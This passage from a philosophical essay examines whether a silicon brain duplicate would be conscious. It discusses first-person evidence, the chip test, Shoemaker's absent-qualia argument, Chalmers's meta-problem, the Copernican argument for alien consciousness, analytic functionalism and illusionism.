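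This complaint is fair when applied to theories of human minds, but psychology's success with humans doesn't carry over to duplicates. Different procedures usually produce different reaction times and patterns of error, so psychologists can use these to tell the procedures apart. A duplicate has the same reaction times and makes the same errors as the original. Psychologists can also assume that their volunteers' brains work in broadly similar ways, but a sceptic will not accept the assumption that a silicon brain is similar in every way that matters.

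### Evidence from one's own case

Usher and colleagues think the mistake is treating reports as the basic evidence. You don't need to report seeing a bright shape on a blank screen to know that you see it, and you can reasonably expect that someone with a similar brain would see it too. To test the hypothesis that human consciousness requires recurrent processing, they suggest that a researcher could use magnetic pulses to disrupt the feedback in part of her own visual system and check whether her experience changed. She would not need to accept the hypothesis to interpret the result.

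The suggestion shows that the fourth step of the unfolding argument is too strong, at least for people. Evidence about the brain can support a theory without circularity if the researcher can also compare it with her own experience. But the pulses would disrupt both the loop and its function, as Usher and colleagues expect. If the shape faded from view, those who think the loop itself matters and those who think only its function matters could both say they had predicted it. To separate these views, the surgeon would have to replace the loop with a feedforward circuit that performed exactly the same function, but then the researcher would report that nothing had changed.

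Usher and colleagues list three conditions for trusting what someone says about their experience. We should have no reason to think the person is lying, the mechanisms that connect experience to speech must be reliable, and we must know that the person resembles us "along relevant dimensions", such as brain structure and information processing. A silicon duplicate processes information as we do, but its brain is made of a different material. It meets the third condition only if that difference is irrelevant, so we cannot use the condition to find out whether material is relevant.

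They offer two responses without insisting on either. The first is a "humility principle", under which scientists remain silent for now about systems very unlike us. The second, more ambitious response is to extend theories beyond humans by analogy, or by looking for the simplest explanation that covers both humans and other systems. Both are sensible, but a scientist who chooses the second is relying on considerations like the generality and simplicity discussed earlier, and has no new experimental result about duplicates.

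### A theorist with a simulated brain

Shanahan shows how little first-person evidence would help by imagining that the patient is Tononi. Tiny machines in Tononi's brain pass each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which works out the output. The computer also takes over the connections between simulated neurons, since chips linked by physical loops might keep a high Φ. Nobody tells Tononi about the procedure, and the resulting Twin Tononi still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious.

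Someone then shows Twin Tononi a scan revealing that his brain is simulated. He can distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the view that a simulated brain has no experience. Shanahan thinks Twin Tononi would have to do the third, because the evidence is sound and Tononi and Koch regard their own consciousness as the one thing they are certain of.

Like Joe, Twin Tononi would say the same things whether or not his experience had survived. He also might not change his mind. Tononi has a biological brain, so he would be right to reject such a scan as a fake, and Twin Tononi would reject it in the same words.

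Shanahan then imagines offering Tononi 10,000 dollars to have his brain replaced by a simulation that will be tortured. The experimenters will erase every memory of the torture before restoring his neurons. According to the theory, nobody will feel any pain. Shanahan expects that even a poor and dedicated believer would refuse, but a refusal might show only that the believer is not certain. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the theory would still see a one-in-ten chance of being tortured, and could reasonably want more than 10,000 dollars to accept that risk.

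Shanahan's better argument is about self-knowledge. Matching chains of cause and effect lead Tononi and his twin to claim that they are conscious. Tononi doesn't base his claim on a measurement of his Φ, and Shanahan says that the level of Φ plays no part in either chain, so it is hard to see why Tononi should be any more entitled to the claim than his twin. A supporter of the theory could answer that the loops in Tononi's brain help to cause what he says, even though the number that measures them does not, just as a fever can make people say they feel ill whether or not anyone takes their temperature. This may explain why Tononi's claim is knowledge and his twin's is not, but it doesn't give either man a way to tell by introspection which of the two he is.

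### Commander Data and the problem of levels

Block described the general difficulty in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), using Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Data's mind is organised like a person's, which seems to be a reason to think he is conscious, but he is made of different material, which seems to be a reason to doubt it. Block argues that we have no rational way to choose between these reasons, and Usher and colleagues quote his remark that "we lack a conception of any ground of belief". Scientists start from human beings, the only creatures we know to be conscious. To find out whether a theory also holds for creatures like Data, they would need evidence from such creatures, which they could use only if they already knew whether those creatures were conscious.

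Data is a harder case than Robot. He shares our everyday psychology, but he need not have a part for each neuron. Someone could therefore accept organisational invariance at the level of neurons and remain undecided about Data. Block's argument still applies to Robot, because Robot also differs physically from every creature we know to be conscious.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz reached a similar conclusion in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003). He thinks scientists can find a good theory of human consciousness but could not confirm that a computer was conscious. In people, a certain psychology, organisation of neurons and cell chemistry always occur together, so nobody can tell which of these levels consciousness depends on.

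Comparisons between people can still reveal a good deal about R. If disrupting a process regularly ends experience, that is evidence that R includes the process or something it affects. If people stay conscious without a structure, R does not include that structure. The cerebellum contains a great many neurons, but Usher and colleagues note that it seems to play no particular role in producing human consciousness. However, comparisons between people cannot show that R excludes something every conscious person has, such as living neurons.

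Prinz's conclusion is strongest if the only way to learn that a property doesn't matter is to observe a conscious being without it. Scientists sometimes rely on simplicity instead. They believe that gravity acts on stars they have never visited because the simplest theory of the cases they have studied makes no exception for distant stars. But they can also check this by watching how those stars move. With a silicon duplicate, we would have to rely on simplicity alone, so agnosticism is more reasonable about the duplicate than about the stars.

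### Trying the chip on yourself

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a way round the problem in *Artificial You* (2019). Her *chip test* is a real-life version of the first stages of Chalmers's story. Surgeons replace a part of your brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, while you watch for changes in your experience. If some of it disappears, and better chips of the same kind keep failing, that is evidence that the chips' material cannot support consciousness, whereas noticing no loss is evidence that it can. The test is attractive because a person could take it without first choosing a theory of consciousness.

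David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected to the test in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021). They argued that people who doubt that chips support experience should also doubt a patient who reports no loss, while people who trust the patient have less need of the test. Schwitzgebel later raised a similar objection to the fading qualia argument.

The two possible results show how the problem arises:

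| What the patient says | What it shows about the chip | Can it settle whether a *duplicate* is conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| "Part of my vision has gone" | It has not preserved everything the old tissue did | No, because the patient is no longer a duplicate |
| "Nothing has changed" | It may have preserved everything the old tissue did | No, because a perfect duplicate says this either way |

Taking the test yourself would feel more convincing than watching someone else take it, but a chip that matched your neurons would leave both your judgements and your words unchanged.

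The test could still be useful. If a patient reported losing vision, engineers would learn that the chip had left out something important, and repeated failures with every kind of silicon chip would make it doubtful that silicon duplicates were possible. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that the test could inform people who already hold suitable views about consciousness. Someone who thinks chips might fail could learn a great deal from it if they already accept the introspection premise, that a patient would notice the failure.

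### What critics can fairly ask for

If critics want an experimentally confirmed theory that covers duplicates, it seems nobody can ever give them one. Sceptics who claim to know that a duplicate would lack experience face the same obstacle, since they would need to show that R includes living tissue. A critic who insists on experimental confirmation should therefore be agnostic about duplicates rather than conclude that silicon brains are unconscious.

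It is fairer to ask for a reason to believe the bridge premise without presupposing that duplicates are conscious. A well-tested theory of human consciousness could supply part of such a reason. Suppose researchers could predict what people experience, in detail and across many experiments, from how information moves through their brains, and adding facts about cell chemistry never improved the predictions. A sceptic could still add "and neurons must carry the information" to the theory. The addition would be consistent with all the data but would explain none of them, so the sceptic would need another reason for it.

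With the theory, the surgeon would also know more exactly what to worry about. If physical loops were essential in people, a simulation on an ordinary computer would be a riskier copy than a brain of chips wired in loops. If only broadcasting mattered, the dispute would be over whether broadcasting by chips is enough, which is a narrower question than whether the surgeon has preserved "everything relevant". A person can weigh simplicity against the worry that neurons matter without knowing every other fact about the brain. But the human evidence can't establish that chips are enough, so a proponent who says they are still needs a further argument.

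## Arguments for conscious duplicates that use no theory

Some philosophers have tried to supply that further argument without neuroscience. They start from ordinary facts, such as that people know when they are in pain, or from the size of the universe, and argue that it would be strange if only brains like ours had experiences. A doubter can't dismiss these arguments just by pointing out that scientists disagree about consciousness. But they should persuade a doubter only if someone undecided about duplicates has reason to accept the premises.

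### How you know that you are in pain

Shoemaker argued in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) that a functional duplicate without experience is logically impossible. He was answering Ned Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain yet feel like nothing.

Pain makes people wince and think they are injured. It also makes them believe that they feel a certain unpleasant way. Shoemaker calls this belief a *qualitative belief*. Any state with the same causes and effects as pain would produce the same belief, so a duplicate whose pains felt like nothing would still believe that they hurt.

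If a duplicate's pains could feel like nothing, how do you know that yours feel like anything? You would behave the same way if they didn't, and you would reach the same answer by introspection. A brain scan might show that you have neurons and the duplicate doesn't, but this helps only if you already know that pains in neurons come with a feeling. Shoemaker concludes that if your evidence is enough for you to know that you are in pain, it is also enough in the duplicate's case. If it isn't enough, nobody has ever known that they were in pain, which he finds absurd.

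A doubter might say that the duplicate can't have the belief because it lacks the feeling the belief is about. Shoemaker distinguishes the belief that you feel *this* particular way from the belief that you feel some way or other. He concedes that nobody can define the first belief by its causal role without mentioning the feeling, but he sees no special difficulty with the second. The argument seems to need only the second.

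Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, restates the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a duplicate of pain could lack feeling, then the feeling of pain makes no difference to what pain causes.
2. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
3. People know that their pains feel a certain way.
4. So a duplicate of pain could not lack feeling.

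The second premise comes from the causal theory of knowledge, according to which you can know about something only if it helps cause your belief about it. A person can accept the second and third premises without having thought about silicon, so the argument doesn't obviously beg the question.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a duplicate has some experience. Shoemaker accepts that one person's colours could be the reverse of another's. He thinks this idea makes sense because a reversal *within* one person would be detectable. The person would remember how things used to look, and an animal that had learned to choose one colour would start choosing the opposite one and be surprised to get no reward.

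### A computer that runs on fluid

Block rejects the first premise. A hydraulic computer works by pushing fluid through pipes, and would stop working without the fluid. An electronic computer could have the same functional organisation with no fluid, but that doesn't show that the fluid makes no difference to the hydraulic one. In the same way, the feeling of pain might be what makes you wince, while something else, which Block calls *ersatz pain*, makes the duplicate wince.

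He thinks Shoemaker pictured feelings as more like the colours of the wires inside a sealed computer. The colours have no effect on what the machine does, so nobody outside could find out what they are. If feelings were like that, we couldn't know about them either. But a doubter can say feelings are like the fluid, and that we know about them because they affect us.

The argument also faces problems if "makes no difference" means only that *some other state* could have the same effects without the feeling. The first premise is then trivially true, since this is just what it means for ersatz pain to be possible. But the second premise now implies that we cannot know about anything whose effects something else could have produced. Block calls the second premise "entirely question-begging" on this reading. The premise is also implausible in other cases. You know that there is a table in front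 of you, even though the right stimulation of your brain could have given you the same belief without a table.

The two readings would be equivalent if pain were nothing but a causal role, because any state with that role would be pain. Block points out that assuming this would beg the question, since it is what he and Shoemaker disagree about. In his reply to Block, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker accepts that functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind if a duplicate of pain could lack feeling.

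Block's answer still leaves the doubter with an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose a hospital replaces the brains of half its sleeping patients with perfect silicon copies, and you wake up there with a headache. If you believe that silicon copies feel nothing, you surely shouldn't think there is a 50 per cent chance that you have no headache, because you can infer from the headache that you still have your original brain. But if the belief about silicon is right, every patient with a silicon brain will reason in the same way and reach the wrong conclusion. The doubter has to say that you have evidence the others lack, although neither you nor they could ever detect the difference.

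Some philosophers accept this. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, says that our beliefs about experience are justified by our immediate acquaintance with it, not by the way it causes those beliefs. On this view, the second premise may be false even on its more natural reading. So although Chalmers thinks duplicates would be conscious, he has a reason to reject Shoemaker's argument for that conclusion.

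Block doesn't claim to have shown that ersatz pain is possible. In his example, a little man inside a body's head looks up your next state in a huge table and presses buttons to make the body move as you would. Block admits that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He also thinks the system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. If so, it has no false beliefs about being in pain, and it isn't an example of the puzzling duplicate Shoemaker described.

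### Whether true claims would be a matter of luck

A duplicate would also say that consciousness is hard to explain. The *meta-problem* of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why people say and think this. He expects that scientists could solve it by describing how brains process information, without mentioning experience. Such a description would apply equally to a silicon copy, so the same explanation would account for your claims to be conscious and for the copy's. If the copy's claims were false, yours would seem to be true by luck.

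Chalmers uses this to argue that anyone who says a certain process is the basis of consciousness should be able to explain how it plays a central part in producing our judgements about consciousness. He thinks biological theories such as Block's have trouble with this challenge, because silicon duplicates would make the same judgements without the biology.

But a process can be central in one system and absent from another. Suppose the fire alarm in your building rings when smoke reaches a sensor. The alarm next door has no sensor, and an electrician has wired it to ring whenever yours does. If only your building catches fire, the other alarm is wrong, but yours is right because smoke set it off, not by luck. If biological processes produce both your experiences and your reports about them, your reports are accurate for a similar reason. The copy makes the same reports because someone built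 it to match you.

Chalmers calls this kind of reply *realizationism* and allows that it may work for biological theories. He still thinks it is partly luck that experience, and not something else, carries out these processes in us. *Consciousness & Coincidence*, a response to his paper, questions this with an apparent counterexample, the view that experiences are *identical* to certain carbon-based biological states, which also carry out the processes behind our reports. On that view, the states and the experiences have no separate connection that could have failed to hold.

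The argument from luck works better against the dualist mentioned earlier, who thinks that experiences cause nothing and that a law of nature happens to attach them only to neurons. Organisational invariance removes this accident, because it implies that the claims are true wherever the organisation that produces them occurs. But if experiences cause nothing, it is still luck that the law connects them to that organisation.

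One could remove this luck too by holding that feelings are, by their nature, powers to cause certain effects. Chalmers discusses a strong version of this view, based on work by Hedda Hassel Mørch, on which only consciousness could play the relevant causal roles, so duplicates would have to be conscious. But someone who takes ersatz pain seriously thinks that something else could play the role of pain, and wanting to avoid a coincidence gives them only a weak reason to change their mind.

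Another way to avoid the coincidence is to conclude that nobody's claims to be conscious are true. Chalmers presents the coincidence argument as a case for illusionism, the view that consciousness is a kind of introspective illusion. In 1987, in his first serious article on the subject, he had instead argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and be puzzled by this, so a convincing theory must count machines as conscious. In 2018 he was more cautious about treating such reports as a test for consciousness. He mentions a program by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris that reproduces some features of our reports but is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious.

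### Replacing the logs on a fire

The molecules in a living brain change constantly while the brain keeps working as before. Chalmers argues that if experience depended on such details, our qualia might be "dancing" all the time. We don't believe they are, so experience must not depend on these details. He then says there seems to be no principled reason why a change to silicon should matter if these changes don't.

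The belief that our experience is steady depends on the assumption that we would notice if it weren't. The dancing qualia argument relies on the same assumption, but here Chalmers applies it only to people with ordinary brains. A doubter who distrusts the reports of someone with a silicon visual cortex can still trust their own memory of how an apple looked a minute ago. So the doubter has more reason to accept the first part of the argument than the story about the switch.

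Even if a brain stays conscious as its parts are replaced with new ones of the same kind, this doesn't show that it would stay conscious if they were replaced with silicon. A fire can last all night if you replace each log as it burns down, so it doesn't depend on any particular log, but it might still go out if you used stones instead. You might discover that coal works too, but you would learn this by burning coal, not by watching more logs burn.

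Comparisons between animals suggest that consciousness is compatible with a slightly wider range of physical differences. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, note that molluscs and vertebrates use different, though overlapping, sets of signalling molecules. Many mollusc nerve cells also lack the sharp division between branches that receive signals and branches that send them. If octopuses are conscious, as many researchers suspect, then consciousness is possible despite these differences too. But octopuses are still made of the same basic kinds of molecule as people.

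A doubter who thinks consciousness depends on chemistry rather than function could use a distinction from Pober and Schwitzgebel, who say that two living things belong to different *chemical kinds* if they are composed of different inorganic molecules or different organic building blocks, such as amino acids. Ordinary changes in a brain don't change its chemical kind, but replacing neurons with silicon chips does. The doubter still has to explain why experience should stop there. Until they do, the fact that people's experience stays steady through ordinary brain changes is some evidence that fine physical details don't matter, but it is weak evidence about a material as different as silicon.

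### Minds with a different chemistry

We could learn more if we knew of conscious beings made from other chemicals. Nobody has found any, but Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that we should expect them to exist. They call a species *behaviourally sophisticated* if it can pursue complex goals and can communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whatever happens inside its members. They assume that such species have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. Since there are about a trillion galaxies, this requires only one such species per billion galaxies.

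Cosmologists assume by default that the Earth doesn't occupy a favoured place in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this *Copernican principle* to consciousness. They say that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume we aren't privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings. If all the others wrote poetry and built spacecraft without feeling anything, we would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious.

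Pober and Schwitzgebel add that these species probably don't all share our chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins mainly from twenty amino acids, and researchers have found thousands of other sets that would be about as good in certain respects. In sulphuric acid, which is present in the clouds of Venus, living things might use silicon in some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen have in our molecules. The chemists they cite consider life with a silicon backbone "almost certainly impossible", so carbon would still have to form the backbone. Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that consciousness has *substrate flexibility*, meaning that it can occur in several materials but perhaps not in all of them, just as a cup can be glass or ceramic but not air.

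Some invented figures show what the argument can establish. Suppose that only 2 per cent of behaviourally sophisticated species share our chemistry. Treat humanity as a species picked at random from the whole group, which turned out to be conscious, and update three views about material:

| View | Starting probability | Chance that a random species is conscious | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
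| Only our chemistry works | 50% | 2% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Any living chemistry works, but chips don't | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 59% |
| Any material works, including chips | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 39% |

The probability that only our chemistry can produce consciousness has fallen almost to zero. The view that computer chips can produce it has nearly doubled in probability, but so has the view that only living things can be conscious, so the odds between them are still 2 to 3. None of the species in the example has a brain made of chips, so the fact that humans are conscious doesn't favor either of these two views over the other.

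A doubter can object to treating humanity as a random pick. If a lottery notifies only the winners, everyone who hears from it has won, and their winning is no evidence that most tickets win. Perhaps only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, in which case the third column should read 100 per cent in every row, and our being conscious doesn't favour any row over the others. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider a similar worry about the choice of comparison group. They suggest counting anything behaviourally sophisticated as an observer, conscious or not, and imagining how we would look to a neutral alien, who would presumably see us as just one behaviourally sophisticated species among others. This is a sensible default, but someone who thinks that only a conscious being can be an observer has a reason to reject it.

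Whether or not this objection succeeds, a person can find the Copernican principle plausible before deciding anything about silicon, which makes it a better starting point than a description of the duplicate. But the argument's conclusion is different from the bridge premise. An alien with hydraulic nerves need not have the functional organisation of a human being, and the argument doesn't imply that it has human experiences. Pober and Schwitzgebel reject the replacement argument because they think that probably only another biological neuron can do exactly what a neuron does.

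Pober and Schwitzgebel also disagree about chips. Pober thinks we should assume a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise, and that the example of the aliens gives us no such reason for the chips in today's computers. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept several materials, we have no good reason to draw a line at any particular one. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he says the burden of proof then falls on whoever draws it. He adds that if two systems learn, plan and communicate equally well and only one is conscious, consciousness can't be the important psychological property we took it to be.

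Even Schwitzgebel doesn't think a robot deserves the same default presumption of consciousness as an alien. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when engineers design a machine to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, those signs stop being good evidence, because the design already explains them. This rule is hard to apply to a functional duplicate. Its makers copied the brain's internal organisation as well as the outward signs, so it is more than a mimic in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense. But it speaks like a conscious being because someone copied one, whereas an alien's speech has no such explanation.

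### What the word "pain" means

According to *analytic functionalism*, the meaning of "conscious" is enough to show that a duplicate is conscious. The philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong held views of this kind. In Armstrong's version, as Chalmers describes it, all our concepts of mental states are concepts of causal roles.

Block describes a method, due to Lewis, for stating such definitions. Here is a very small example. Start with a theory that uses two mental words: injury causes *pain*, pain causes groaning and *worry*, and worry causes phone calls to the doctor. Then replace the mental words with placeholders:

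*There are two states such that injury causes the first, the first causes groaning and the second, and the second causes phone calls to the doctor.*

To be in pain is to be in the first of these states. The definition no longer contains any mental words, so it isn't circular. A realistic version would work the same way with many more states. A silicon duplicate of an injured person is in a state with the right causes and effects, so by definition it is in pain.

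This is a tautology, but it is more informative than one that results from copying "everything relevant", because the analytic functionalist says which causal roles are relevant. An engineer could check whether a machine has states that play those roles. If the definition is correct, the bridge premise is true and nobody needs an experiment to prove it, and anyone who doubts that the duplicate is conscious is confused about what their own words mean. The argument therefore depends on whether the definition is correct.

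Realists about experience deny that "she is in pain" means only that she is in a state with certain causes and effects. Thomas Nagel objected in 1970, in a remark that Chalmers quotes, that if Armstrong were right, it would be "a complete mystery" that people have worried about whether others have minds. If the sentence meant only that, anyone who knew she was in such a state would have nothing left to wonder about. But people do wonder whether someone with all the right states might feel nothing. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* reports that such a creature seems perfectly imaginable to critics of functionalism.

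An analytic functionalist can answer that people often fail to see what follows from their own concepts. Someone who understands the word "prime" can still wonder whether 91 is prime, but they will stop wondering when they see that 91 is 7 times 13. The doubt about duplicates, however, remains after a person has learned everything about how the duplicate works. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the functionalist's definition, though it doesn't refute it, since people can be stubbornly confused.

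The definition might work better with more detail. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia*, a paper from 1996, argues that believers in absent qualia take too simple a view of functional analysis, which can go below the level of thoughts. But people understood the word "pain" long before anyone had heard of neurons, so the more an analysis includes about how the brain works, the less likely it is to be what they meant.

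Someone can reject the definition without being a dualist. Papineau's *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) defends what he calls orthodox a posteriori physicalism. On this kind of view, experiences are physical, but we can't establish this by analysing concepts, just as nobody could have worked out from the word "water" that water is H2O. A physicalist of this kind may think that pain is a functional state or a state of neurons. The meaning of the word "pain" leaves both possibilities open, so we can't conclude from it that a duplicate would be conscious.

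### If experience is an illusion

Chalmers thinks our ordinary concept of experience is plainly not functional. He therefore says that a philosopher who accepts consciousness only in a functional sense is really denying that it exists in the ordinary sense. The website Reducing Suffering similarly treats analytic functionalism as equivalent to eliminating qualia. Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett openly defend such a position, which Frankish calls *illusionism*.

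Illusionists hold that introspection misleads us about our own brains. When you look at a glass of milk at sunset, your experience seems to have a special felt quality. *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett's attack on the idea of such qualities, introduces qualia as "the ways things seem to us". According to illusionists, your brain represents you as having such a quality, but the quality doesn't exist. A duplicate with the same organisation would contain the same representation, so it would be under the same illusion.

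According to illusionism, a duplicate has everything you have. If "conscious" means being in the functional states that produce the illusion of felt qualities, you are both conscious. If it means having real felt qualities, neither of you is, and it is only vacuously true that every duplicate of a conscious being is conscious. Either way, illusionism rules out the difference between a person and their duplicate that someone who doubts organisational invariance believes in.

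The realist answers that illusionists have to deny too much. Most realists could accept that people are wrong to think experience is non-physical or impossible to describe. But Chalmers points out that the puzzle about consciousness arises just from the fact that there is something it is like to be us. To get rid of the puzzle, an illusionist has to deny this fact or say that it makes no sense. Explaining an ordinary illusion doesn't require denying that there is an experience. A traveller who sees a mirage is wrong about the water but still has an experience like that of seeing water. Similarly, the realist says that if a toothache only seems to hurt, that seeming is itself the experience they meant.

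An illusionist will reply that "seeming to hurt" is just a kind of judgement, which needs no felt quality, and that a duplicate would give the realist's speech about toothache word for word. The realist can use Block's answer that the pain may cause the speech in a person even if something else causes it in the duplicate.

Illusionism may still be right, and Chalmers says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But it is an odd way to persuade someone who worries that a silicon patient would feel nothing. To accept it, they would have to stop believing that they themselves feel anything in the sense they had in mind, and they are probably much surer that they do than of anything they believe about silicon.
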